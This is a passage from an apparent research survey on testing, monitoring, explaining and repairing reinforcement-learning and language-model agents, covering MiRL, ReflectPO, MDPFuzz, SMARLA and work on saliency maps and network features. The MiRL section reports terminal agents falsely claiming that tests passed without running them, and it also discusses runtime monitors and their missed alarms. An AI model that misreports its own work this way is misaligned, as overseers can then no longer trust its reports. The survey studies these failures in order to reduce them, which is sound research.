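| Mask network | Exploration bonus (RICE) | 0.30 | 3,756 |
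| Language model | Exploration bonus | 0.35 | 3,789 |
| Mask network | Language model | 0.40 | 3,802 |
| Language model | Language model | 0.50 | 3,891 |

Better states helped a little on their own, and better rewards helped slightly more. The two worked best together, probably because the reward could then address the mistake the model had found. The differences between the middle rows are small compared with the variation across runs, which is about 70 points in Hopper, so only the advantage of the full combination is reasonably clear.

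### MiRL

Newer work applies these ideas to language-model agents. *MiRL* (Tian, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. An agent may take dozens of steps and fail because of one or two, such as reporting that the tests passed without running them.

The team first profiled the errors of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 2,017 tasks. A larger model checked each step and flagged those likely to lead to failure. It also wrote a correction so that the agent could continue and reveal later errors. Another model then sorted the 12,746 flagged steps into types. Eight types accounted for 52.1% of the errors, and at least one of the eight occurred in 75.4% of the tasks. The most common type was false claims about tests.

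MiRL starts training episodes just before these errors. It recreates each situation by rerunning the earlier commands in a fresh copy of the environment and checking that each gives the same output as before. Only 219 of the 640 selected starting points passed this check, and they came from 189 tasks. The agent then continues the task, and a separate language model reads its next five steps to judge whether it has avoided the original error. The agent earns a reward only if it avoids the error and the finished work passes the tests. Unlike RICE, MiRL would not reward a run in which the agent falsely claimed to have checked its work but happened to be right. Because the five steps include the agent's written reasoning, this reward may also penalise what the agent writes, which has its own risks.

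Tian and colleagues compared MiRL with TMax-4B, the same base model trained by a standard method that draws on 14,600 tasks. MiRL scored 51.8% on the benchmark Terminal-Bench Lite, and TMax-4B scored 47.4%. However, the team used scores on this benchmark to choose which version of each agent to report, so the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a cleaner test. Over 16 runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, MiRL averaged 21.1% and TMax-4B 20.2%, with a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the two agents are about equally good on that benchmark. MiRL used 35% as many training runs as TMax-4B and cost 56% as much to train, including the language models that found and judged the errors.

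The team also added the parts of MiRL one at a time:

| Training on 189 tasks | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random tasks, starting from the beginning | 43.4% | 17.6% |
| Tasks where the common errors occur, starting from the beginning | 37.4% | 16.5% |
| The same tasks, starting just before an error | 45.3% | 18.0% |
| The same starts, with a reward for avoiding the error | 51.8% | 21.3% |

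Choosing tasks by their errors made the agent worse, because these tasks were harder and the agent more often failed every attempt, which gave it nothing to learn from. Starting just before the errors made up for this, but the result was only 1.9 points better than ordinary training on random tasks. The advantage was larger when the reward took account of what the error was. These comparisons don't include starts from random points in the same tasks, a control that proved important for RICE in Hopper, so some of the benefit may come from having less of the task left to complete.

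MiRL reduced the errors it targeted. In new situations where the original model had made false claims about tests, it repeated the error in 26.7% of attempts, compared with 8.1% after MiRL training and 22.5% for TMax-4B. The judge was the same model used in MiRL's training, but the drop was similar with a different judge, from 29.8% to 11.7%. A developer can therefore check whether each named fault has become less common, which is harder with RICE's unnamed critical states. The team trained only one base model, once with each method, so the results might differ with another model or run.

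### ReflectPO

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) locates errors by comparing the agent's own attempts at the same task. Suppose eight attempts begin with the same steps. Four then check an account balance before making a transfer, and three of those succeed. The other four make the transfer immediately, and only one succeeds. The success rates are 75% and 25%, so the choice seems to matter. ReflectPO looks for the points where such differences are largest. Unlike a mask, this comparison also shows that the agent can make a better choice. The method separately looks for loops, in which the agent repeats the same actions and gets the same results.

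A stronger language model compares the worse attempt with a better one, or examines the loop, and writes a hint. The system restores the environment to a saved state after the mistake, and the agent continues with the hint. Before updating the policy, ReflectPO removes the hint from the text so that the agent learns to recover without it. Actions after the hint receive credit according to how much the final reward improved, while actions in the original attempts receive credit according to how much they changed the chance of success. In the example, the average success rate is 50% before the choice, so checking the balance receives a credit of 0.25 and skipping the check receives −0.25, before scaling.

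Li and Cai trained two sizes of the Qwen3 model and tested them on BFCL-v3 and τ²-Bench, which measure how well agents use software tools over long conversations. The larger model's overall score rose from 39.6 to 45.4, compared with 42.8 for the best alternative, a training method called GiGPO. The smaller model rose from 33.2 to 36.6, compared with 35.3 for GiGPO.

About half of the larger model's advantage over Reinforce++, the training method ReflectPO builds on, came from assigning credit more precisely. This raised the score from 41.3 to 43.2 without any hints or restarts. Adding recovery attempts at the points where the agent's choices diverged raised it to 45.3, and adding attempts at loops as well barely changed it. The comparison didn't test hints at random points, so it doesn't show how much of the gain depends on finding the right points.

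The agent's ability to recover from errors improved less than its scores. Before training, it corrected 18.7% of its errors later in the same attempt. Training with Reinforce++ barely changed this rate, and training with ReflectPO produced a rate 2.5 percentage points higher than Reinforce++ did. The trained agent therefore still left most of its errors uncorrected.

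## The case for testing and predicting failure without explanations

Automatic repair from critical states starts with a claim that certain steps decided the outcome. On simulated robots, RICE did nearly as well when it restarted from random states instead of critical ones. Many researchers in software testing would drop the claim. They think a developer needs to find the situations in which an agent fails, and that a program can do this by trying situations and recording the results.

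A failed test shows what the agent actually did, whereas an explanation can misdescribe the agent. If a delivery robot falls when it starts two metres from a staircase, the developer can see the failure even if the robot's Q-values or saliency maps are misleading. The developer can then repeat the test after a repair. Many testing methods also work without access to the agent's network, so a customer could test an agent whose maker keeps the network secret.

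The main difficulty is cost, since a failure that occurs once in 10,000 episodes takes about 30,000 random tests to find reliably. But failures are seldom spread evenly. Suppose that 1% of starting states account for 90% of the failures. The failure rate from those starts is

0.9 × 0.0001 / 0.01 = 0.009

or 0.9%, which is 90 times the overall rate. About 330 tests there give a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The tester has to know which starts are dangerous but not why. The remaining failures lie in the other 99% of starts, where the agent fails about once in 99,000 episodes, and a tester who never looks there will never find them.

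### MDPFuzz

Search-based testing uses the results of earlier tests to choose later ones. Fuzzing is a common version in which a program makes small random changes to an input and keeps the changed inputs that look promising. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) applied fuzzing to agents that make sequences of decisions. Each test starts the agent in some situation and lets it run. A rule called a test oracle then determines whether the run counts as a failure, for instance because a car has hit something.

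The team did not count odd decisions as failures, because agents usually recover from them. When they forced a driving agent to steer fully left or right in one frame out of 100, none of 1,000 runs ended in a collision. Even when they did this in half of the frames, only 11.5% of runs ended in one.

MDPFuzz changes only the starting situation, such as the positions of the cars, since changing a scene midway could create events that never happen on a road. It works as follows:

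1. It draws random starts for two hours and runs the agent from each.
2. It shifts each start slightly and runs the agent again. The start's sensitivity is the change in return divided by the size of the shift.
3. It picks a start, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity, and changes it at random within realistic limits.
4. It runs the agent from the new start and saves the start if the agent crashes.
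5. If the agent doesn't crash, MDPFuzz adds the new start to its collection when the return was lower than before or the run went through an unfamiliar sequence of states.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 for 12 hours.

Suppose moving the delivery robot's start by 0.1 metres lowers its return from 10 to 4 near a staircase, but only from 10 to 9.9 in a corridor. The sensitivities are 60 and 1, so MDPFuzz is 60 times as likely to pick the start near the staircase. HIGHLIGHTS could miss the staircase if the robot's Q-values were wrong, but MDPFuzz uses the returns the robot actually earns.

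To judge familiarity, MDPFuzz estimates how common each state and each pair of consecutive states has been so far:

density = p(s₀) × p(s₀, s₁)/p(s₀) × p(s₁, s₂)/p(s₁) × …

A run with a density below a set threshold counts as unfamiliar. The table shows the average results of three 12-hour searches for each system.

| System under test | Tests | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Driving agent trained by reinforcement learning | 3,477 | 162 |
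| Driving agent trained to imitate an expert | 3,167 | 88 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 161,543 | 136 |
| Team of agents that must reach landmarks without colliding | 531,200 | 81 |
| Two-legged walking robot | 6,602 | 124 |

The first driving agent had won one track of a public competition, and it crashed only once during the two hours of random sampling.

To repair the aircraft system, Pang and colleagues labelled the frames from crash runs by hand with actions that would have avoided the collision, then trained the networks further on these frames and an equal number of ordinary ones. A new 12-hour search found 29 crashes, compared with 139 before. The average return from 3,000 ordinary starts hardly changed, from 30.73 to 30.74. The repair required people to know what the networks should have done, but not why they had chosen badly. The networks had originally learned from labelled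 examples, not by reinforcement learning, so the repair used the same kind of training.

### How far to trust the fault counts

Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious bugs in the original MDPFuzz code. In the landmark task, for example, the code stored each run's final state instead of its initial state, so later tests began with the game already over.

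One study reimplemented MDPFuzz, ran 5,000 tests with it on each of seven tasks, and compared it with random testing and a simpler fuzzer that doesn't measure familiarity. Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing in six of the tasks. But the simpler one found at least as many as MDPFuzz in all seven, including 175% more on the aircraft system. In most tasks, MDPFuzz also spent more time computing familiarity than testing the agent.

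The exception was Lunar Lander, where neither fuzzer did better than chance. This is worrying because failures were also rarest there. The well-trained agent failed from only about 0.5% of starts. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried four million evenly spaced starts and found that the failures cluster, so a good search should have had an advantage.

A count of failures also doesn't show how varied they are, since a hundred crashes may come from a single fault. In two tasks, the fuzzers found failures concentrated in particular groups, while random testing found failures that were more widely spread.

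### Metamorphic testing and current tools

Sometimes a tester has no rule for deciding whether a run failed, or can't tell whether a better agent would have avoided the failure. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by comparing two runs. The tester specifies how a change in the situation should affect the outcome, then looks for pairs of runs that don't match. For example, an agent that can balance a pole from a steep starting angle should also balance one that starts closer to upright. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) found more than 100 cases where an agent passed the harder version and failed the easier one. LEGIBLE's symmetries draw on a similar idea.

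Gimitest is an open-source tool for running such tests. Its developers released it because existing tools covered only particular tasks or methods. The user supplies a trained policy, a simulated environment and a testing method. The tool inserts the user's code before and after each simulation step, so a test can set the starting state, distort what the agent observes or record its actions. It works with Gymnasium and PettingZoo, two standard collections of tasks. It can't yet run tests in parallel, and its developers have not studied it with outside simulators such as the one used for the driving agents above.

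Gross and colleagues used Gimitest to compare three searches on Lunar Lander. An evolutionary search and a fuzzer each found specific clusters of failures. Random testing showed that the lander was especially unsafe when an initial force pushed it down and to the right. A developer who used only one search would miss some of the agent's weaknesses. Testers can also train a second agent to search for failures, as researchers did when they trained opponents that beat strong Go programs.

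### Learning to predict failures

A fuzzer learns from tests of the finished agent, which may hardly ever fail. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid trained to stay standing. After 300,000 episodes of training, the typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Collecting enough of these falls to train a predictor would have taken much longer than training the agent.

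The team instead used failures they had already recorded during training, from earlier, weaker versions of the agent. Their predictor is a neural network that takes a starting situation and the stage of training, and estimates the probability of failure. To find a failure of the final agent, a program draws many random starts, runs the agent from the one with the highest estimate, and repeats this until the agent fails.

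When the predictor chose the starting conditions, the humanoid took a median of 33 episodes to fail. Random testing took about 3,100 times as many. Finding a fall took 76 minutes, including 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours. In a driving simulator, the median dropped from 1,000 episodes to 5.

The predictor only has to rank starting positions correctly by how likely the agent is to fail from them. Suppose an early version of the humanoid falls in 10% of episodes from a crouch and 1% from an upright stance, and the final version falls a thousandth as often from both. The ranking is the same for both versions, but finding it takes a thousandth as many episodes with the early one.

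A predictor can also help measure how often an agent fails, as long as the tester corrects for the uneven sampling. In the earlier example, suppose a tester runs 5,000 episodes from the dangerous 1% of starts and 5,000 from the rest. The dangerous starts make up half of the tests but only a hundredth of normal use, so each failure from them counts as 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. About 45 of them will fail, which gives an estimate of

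45 × 0.02 / 10,000 = 0.00009

At the true rate of 0.0001, ten thousand random tests would produce one failure on average, and often none. Uesato and colleagues used a smoother version of this method, in which the chance of testing a start rises with its predicted risk. They needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

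The team acknowledges that the method assumes weaker versions of an agent fail in similar ways to the final one. If an agent picks up a new shortcut late in training, it may fail where earlier versions did well, and the predictor will direct tests away from the fault. The team also reran the final agents from every starting point that had led to a failure in training. One of the five humanoid agents passed all of these tests but still fell from other starting points, so passing them does not prove that an agent is safe.

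### Monitoring a running agent

Any set of tests will miss some failures. A runtime monitor tracks the agent as it runs and raises an alarm when a failure looks likely, so that a person or a backup system can take over. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) is a monitor that uses the agent's Q-values. It rounds them up to multiples of a fixed number, groups states with the same rounded values, and records which groups the agent has visited during the episode. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, uses this record to estimate the probability that the episode will end in a safety violation. SMARLA raises the alarm when the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for this probability reaches 50%.

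The team trained the monitor on 2,200 to 4,000 episodes per task, of which 6% to 13% were unsafe, then tested it on 1,000 new episodes.

| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average warning, in steps | Average share of episode left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain-Car (keep a car from crossing the left border) | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74 | 77% |
| Cart-Pole (keep a cart near the centre of its track) | 99 of 99 | 11 | 105 | 71% |
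| Highway driving (avoid collisions) | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3 | 45% |

SMARLA's results on the first two tasks are excellent, but on the highway it missed about a third of the collisions, and more than half of its alarms were false. The precision of about 96% that Zolfagharian and colleagues report for this task is a weighted average over safe and unsafe episodes, and 94% of the episodes were safe. Warnings came three steps ahead on average, but sometimes only one. Waiting to raise an alarm until the lower end of the confidence interval passed 50% reduced the false alarms only from 46 to 38.

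The team let every episode run to its end after an alarm, so the study measures how well SMARLA predicts accidents, not how many of them a backup system could prevent.

SMARLA can work even when the Q-values are wrong, because it learns which patterns of values tend to come before a violation. But it can't distinguish two states if their Q-values are nearly the same. Suppose the delivery robot wrongly estimates 10 for stopping at the top of a staircase and 10.5 for rolling on, and its estimates at a harmless doorway are 9.8 and 10.6. If SMARLA rounds up to whole numbers, both places become (10, 11). It could then distinguish them only by the other states the robot visited on the way.

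### Repairing an agent from failed tests

A year before LEGIBLE, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, developed a method that uses failed tests to decide what to retrain. In Super Mario Bros., it works like this:

1. A search program tries to complete a level. Whenever Mario dies, it goes back and tries another action.
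2. The points it had to go back to on its successful route become test cases, because death is close there but avoidable.
3. The agent takes over at each of these points and plays a short stretch, with a 1% chance of a random action at each step. It fails the test if Mario dies.
4. A genetic algorithm varies and recombines the successful run for 5,000 episodes, which produces many different ways to complete the level.
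5. The agent retrains on a mixture of its own experience and the parts of these successful runs that lie near the failed tests. The share of successful runs rises gradually to half, to keep the policy from changing too abruptly.

On level 3, the first repair reduced test failures almost to zero, but the agent's score stayed low because it failed at a point that no test covered. The team added successful runs from around that point, and a second repair raised the score while keeping test failures low. On level 4, the first repair fixed most of the failed tests but caused so many new failures elsewhere that the agent became less safe overall. A second repair fixed most of these, though one test still failed in three of five trials.

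Training the agent normally for another 15,000 episodes, the same budget as the two repairs and the search for successful runs, did not make it safer on level 3 and sometimes made it less safe on level 4. In a grid world with lava, repair reduced the average share of failed tests to 0.62%, while longer training did not reduce it.

This is good evidence that longer training can't replace repair. It doesn't show how much the failed tests contributed, because the agents that trained for longer had no successful runs to learn from. A comparison with agents that learned from successful runs in random parts of the level would separate the effect of the failed tests from the effect of the successful runs, much as the comparison with random restarts did for RICE.

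### What a list of failures leaves out

Critics reply that a list of failures does not show what they have in common or which change would prevent them. Suppose a search finds 100 starting points from which a car hits a wall on a bend. The car may have met too few bends in training, its camera may not see far enough ahead, or its reward may favour speed too heavily. Retraining on the 100 starting points might solve the first problem but probably not the others.

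A search also covers only the changes that the tester allows. MDPFuzz moved the cars in the driving simulator but did not change the roads or buildings, and Pang and colleagues note that varying those might require handmade templates. MDPFuzz also searches for low returns, so it can miss failures when the reward is wrong. The traffic-light controller earns its highest returns while the queues grow, so the search would tend to move away from the controller's worst behaviour.

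*Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2026) defines the problem of automatically finding the root cause of a failure from the policy, a simulator and a record of the states the agent went through. A diagnosis program would look for actions whose effects don't match the simulator. If the delivery robot's policy chooses left and the robot moves right, that action is at fault. Such a fault is easy to spot when neither the policy nor the environment involves chance, but harder when it comes and goes or when some states are missing from the record.

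Natan and colleagues provide recorded runs from seven standard tasks for testing diagnosis programs, but no results from any such program yet. All the faults in these runs are actions that were not carried out correctly. If the policy selects a bad action, such as rolling down the stairs, and the robot carries it out correctly, the run matches the simulator and there is no fault to diagnose. The approach could help a developer rule out a broken motor, but it is not designed to find flaws in the policy.

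Some tests do point to a cause. *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) tested an agent that plays a strategy game by looking two moves ahead, using a learned model of what will happen. The tester writes rules that the agent's predictions should obey, such as that a damaged base never regains health, or that swapping the top and bottom halves of the map swaps the predictions too. A database then finds every prediction that breaks a rule. AI researchers who tried the system found previously unknown flaws. If the agent predicts that bases heal, the developer knows which part of its model to correct. However, the method requires an agent that plans ahead using states that people can read.

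### Whether a failure predictor is an explanation

The two sides may be closer than they appear. Advocates of competence profiles count a description of where an agent is weak as an explanation, and a failure predictor contains that information in a form people can't easily read. The predictor for the humanoid is itself a neural network, and SMARLA's inputs are groups of rounded Q-values.

Clustering failures can also help warn of abnormal behaviour, but it doesn't show a developer what to change. Pang and colleagues found that activity patterns in the agents' networks differed between crashes and normal runs, even though the starting situations looked ordinary. They used the distance from these clusters to detect abnormal behaviour. For every system they tested, the detector would rank a random abnormal case above a random normal one more than 78% of the time.

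Test results can become an explanation when they are organised by something people understand. Gross and colleagues tested an agent that moves second in Connect Four, a game in which players drop discs into seven columns. They numbered the columns from 0 to 6 and varied where the first disc went. The agent always won when the disc was in column 0, 3, 4 or 6, and lost when it was in column 1, 2 or 5. These results form a simple competence profile and suggest a cause. Columns 2 and 4 are mirror images, so an agent that wins from one and loses from the other has not learned that the board is symmetrical. A developer could add mirrored games to the training.

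A fair comparison would test a predictor and a competence profile on the same agent. Uesato and colleagues compared their predictor with other ways of choosing tests, but not with a profile that people read. The StarCraft II agent that struggled with siege tanks would be a good candidate, since 1,000 of its episodes are already recorded. Researchers could train a predictor on some of them and check whether it predicts defeats in the rest better than a person who knows only that the agent struggles with siege tanks. They could then have one group of developers repair the agent using the starts with the highest predicted risk and another group using the profile, with the same amount of retraining for each.

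## Whether explanations are true of the agent

A developer who uses an explanation to repair an agent needs the explanation to be correct. Suppose the delivery robot keeps falling down staircases, and a picture of what influenced its decisions highlights the handrail. The developer concludes that handrails confuse the robot and spends a week adding them to the training environment. If the real fault is that the camera misses the edge of the top step, the week is wasted. A wrong diagnosis can also make an agent worse, as happened when a language model removed useful parts of a reward after a false report of reward hacking.

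An explanation is faithful if it describes what drives the agent's behaviour. It can be plausible without being faithful, because plausibility depends only on whether it makes sense to the person who hears it. Saulières distinguishes intrinsic explanations, where people can read the policy itself, from post-hoc ones, derived from a policy after training. A short decision tree that is itself the policy can't misdescribe it, so the dispute over faithfulness is mainly about post-hoc explanations of neural networks. Saliency maps are a good place to start because researchers have both relied on them and tested them.

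### Blurring parts of the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make saliency maps by removing a little information from the screen and measuring how much the policy changes. Their program blurs a small patch around one point. In Pong, a blur over the ball leaves the agent less certain where the ball is. Covering the patch with a grey square would be simpler, but the square's colour and edges are new information that the network might react to. The saliency of the patch is

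saliency = ½ × ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where I is the original screen, I′ is the blurred one, and π gives the network's raw score for each action. Suppose the scores for up, stay and down are 3, 1 and 0, and blurring the ball changes them to 1, 1 and 1. The saliency of the ball is ½ × (4 + 0 + 1), or 2.5. If blurring a corner of the screen changes only the last score, from 0 to 0.2, the corner's saliency is 0.02. The program repeats this every five pixels and colours the screen accordingly. Using the critic's estimate of future return instead of the action scores gives a second map.

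Greydanus and colleagues tested the method on agents they had built with a known fault. They trained agents to imitate an expert at three Atari games and gave some of them a hint, a row of pixels at the top of the screen that encoded the expert's most likely action. Control agents saw random values in that row. All the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly distinguished them in all three games.

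Thirty-one students then watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. After watching ordinary videos, 35.5% said the control agent had the more robust strategy, and 58.1% said so after watching the same videos with saliency maps. Everyone saw the ordinary videos first, so part of the change may come from seeing the videos a second time.

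This is good evidence that a saliency map can expose a shortcut that occupies its own part of the screen, but weaker evidence for people's interpretations of maps from ordinary games, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. For example, the team's Pong agent often won with a shot that the opponent could not return. While the agent was setting up this shot, the map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle. The team inferred that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves that exploits a predictable opponent, but did not test this by changing the opponent. Saliency maps also failed to reveal the enemy-paddle shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues later found in Pong.

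Greydanus and colleagues also used their maps for debugging. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to track the corridors and ignore the ghosts. This led the team to examine the reward, and they noticed that it included no penalty for being caught by a ghost. A developer could add one, but the study did not go beyond diagnosing the problem.

### Turning claims into experiments

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims in 11 papers that cited saliency maps as evidence about an agent. Forty of these claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test. For example, one paper reported that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would disprove this.

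Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned to represent something, which results in a certain behaviour. A researcher can then test the claim by changing the game's internal state and letting the game draw the new screen. Blurring instead changes the picture directly and can produce screens that the game would never show. The network's response to such screens may mean very little.

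They tested three claims on agents trained to play Breakout and Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man:

- **Aiming at tunnels.** A tunnel in Breakout is a gap in the bricks that lets the ball through to the top rows. Tunnels are often salient, and researchers have inferred that agents aim at them. If so, a tunnel should stay salient when it moves sideways. Its saliency fell when the team shifted the bricks to the left and rose when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern.
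- **Using the score as a guide.** The score displayed in Amidar was often as salient as the player. The team froze it, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero every so often or replaced it with random numbers. These changes lowered the agent's reward by different amounts, mostly because it died earlier. But the saliency of the score followed nearly the same course each time.
- **Watching nearby enemies.** Enemies in Amidar seemed to become more salient as they approached the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship, and moving the enemies closer or farther away had no detectable effect on their saliency.

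Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing but not for explaining it. In Amidar, for example, the map correctly highlighted the score, which affected the agent but shouldn't have. A developer would want to know that, but the map did not show how the agent used the score or which changes to the score would hurt the agent's performance.

In the tunnel and enemy experiments, the team measured whether the saliency stayed the same, not whether the agent still sent the ball towards the moved tunnel or still avoided enemies. The agent might do both, so the experiments refute only the practice of inferring these abilities from a saliency map.

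### Features inside the network

A saliency map shows where on the screen something matters, but not what the network detects there. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) recorded the activity of one of the middle layers of a CoinRun agent over a few thousand screens. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard method, to find recurring patterns, or features, in that activity. Many of the features corresponded to objects in the game. One responded to coins, and another to buzzsaws, which kill the player.

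They then measured how much each feature contributed to the critic's estimate, which in this game is roughly the probability of finishing the level:

contribution = a × ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

Here a is the layer's activity, F is the part of the network that turns this activity into an estimate, and ∇F is how steeply the estimate rises with each element of the activity. The formula averages this slope as α scales the activity from zero to its actual level. The contributions add up to the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate when the layer's activity is zero. If these estimates are 90% and 60%, a coin might contribute +40 percentage points and a buzzsaw −10, for a total of 30.

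The agent failed in fewer than 1% of levels, and Hilton and colleagues went through some of these failures frame by frame. In one, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent drifted too far to the right, and by the time the buzzsaw came back into view, it was too late to avoid it. The network chose each action from a single screen, with no memory of earlier ones, so it could not account for the hidden buzzsaw. The team also found moments when the network misread the screen. The estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% because the coin feature responded to a curved yellowish shape in the background. These mistakes lasted a single step and did not affect the agent's behaviour.

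The team tested their reading of the features by editing the network. If the agent uses one feature to detect buzzsaws, then removing that feature should make the agent run into buzzsaws and change nothing else. They altered the weights of the next layer so that it no longer received the chosen feature, and ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels each version failed, by cause.

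| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Feature for left-moving enemies removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both predictions came true. Removing the buzzsaw feature made deaths by buzzsaw 34 times as common and left the other failures about the same. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies also increased failures from right-moving ones, which may be because enemies can change direction. The last row shows that the explanation is incomplete. Removing the buzzsaw feature raised failures by 12.39 percentage points, only 39% of the 31.83-point increase from making buzzsaws invisible, so the agent must have other ways of detecting them.

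The coin feature shows why interpretations need testing. The analysis showed that coins raised the critic's estimate, but this didn't mean the agent was after the coin. When Langosco and colleagues ran the same network on levels with the coin moved, it went past the coin to the end of the level, just as their own agent did. The analysis explained the critic's estimates, which the policy doesn't have to follow, on levels where the coin and the end wall always appeared together. Hilton and colleagues removed features for hazards but not the one for coins. If they had removed the coin feature, the agent would probably have kept finishing levels, which would have been evidence that it wasn't after the coin.

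Hilton and colleagues' method also works worst on the agents that generalise worst. Two researchers rated whether agents' features made sense. On average, they could interpret 84% of the features of agents trained on 100,000 levels. For agents trained on 100 levels, which failed more than a third of new levels, the average was 20%. The ratings were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues regard the link between varied training and readable features as unproven. If the link holds, developers will find it hardest to interpret agents that have memorised their training levels.

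### Changing an agent's plan

An explanation can also describe what an agent is about to do. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of its rules, was planning ahead.

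The study began with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from a network's activity. The agent's network keeps 32 numbers per layer for each square of the board. From these numbers, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and in which direction. Both did much better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

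A good probe shows that information is present, but not that the agent uses it. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a chess-playing network, explains that a network can contain information that its later computations never use. The only way to tell whether they use it is to change the information and observe the output.

Bush and colleagues did this in levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route. If the agent was following a plan stored in this form, it should switch routes and still solve the level.

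| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | Same, random patterns | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns serve as a control because any large disturbance might divert the agent from its usual route, and some random patterns did so quite often. The probes' patterns still worked far better, so the plan the researchers read from the network does seem to guide the agent.

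Probes can nevertheless pick up more than the plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined another agent of the same design and found that single channels, each with one number per square, store the planned moves. A high number in a "right" channel means that the agent will push a box to the right when it reaches that square. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement changed its next move as intended 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% using probes. For box movements, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%. The probes had given weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

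This more exact account led to a repair. The agent had trained on boards ten squares wide and failed on some much larger ones. Taufeeque and colleagues saw that the numbers representing the plan shrank as the route grew longer, so the plan never connected distant boxes and targets. They multiplied the weights that maintain and update the network's memory by 1.2, without retraining. The widest version of a zigzag level that the agent could solve then went from 15 squares to 25, and its limit on another level rose from 20 squares to 40.

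Hilton and colleagues had asked whether editing a network could improve an agent instead of only damaging it, and in this case it did. But the repair was delicate, and with a factor of 1.4 the plan could get stuck in a loop. Strengthening only the channels that store the plan, which seems closest to the diagnosis, worked less well than strengthening the memory weights more broadly. The team knew from the diagnosis what kind of change to try, but had to find the right one by experiment.

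### What an intervention can and cannot show

The best evidence in these studies comes from using an explanation to predict the effect of a change to the game or the network, making the change, and comparing the result with the prediction. If the prediction is specific and turns out to be correct, that is some reason to believe the explanation, especially if a rival explanation predicted something else. StateMask's fidelity score also comes from an intervention, but forcing random actions can show only that a step matters, not why.

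An explanation can pass the test and still be incomplete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, points out that a mechanism may contribute to a behaviour and still be only one of several that produce it. For example, a developer who removed the buzzsaw feature to make the agent ignore buzzsaws would have chosen the right feature but got less than half the effect. Failing the test can also be misleading, because removing a real cause may change nothing if the network has a backup mechanism.

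*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), another review, warns that pushing a network's activity in some direction may suppress a symptom without changing the computation that causes it. Suppose a developer adds a pattern to the delivery robot's network activity that makes it stop more readily near stairs. The robot falls less often, but it still can't detect the edge of the step, and it may fall at a loading dock where the pattern has no effect.

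The result also depends on which test the researcher chooses. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) analyses how measures of faithfulness differ and why they rank the same explanations differently. Saliency maps did well when tested on whether an agent relied on a row of hint pixels, but badly when tested on whether an agent aimed at tunnels. A developer should therefore test an explanation with an intervention close to the planned repair. For example, before adding handrails to the training environment, the developer could remove the handrail from one staircase to see whether the robot still falls.

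### Explanations written by language models

Language models can turn a record of a failed episode into a fluent account of what went wrong, and several of the automatic repair methods depend on such accounts. But if the model already knows the game, it may repeat what it remembers about the game instead of explaining what happened in the episode. Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* with GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Llama 3.2.

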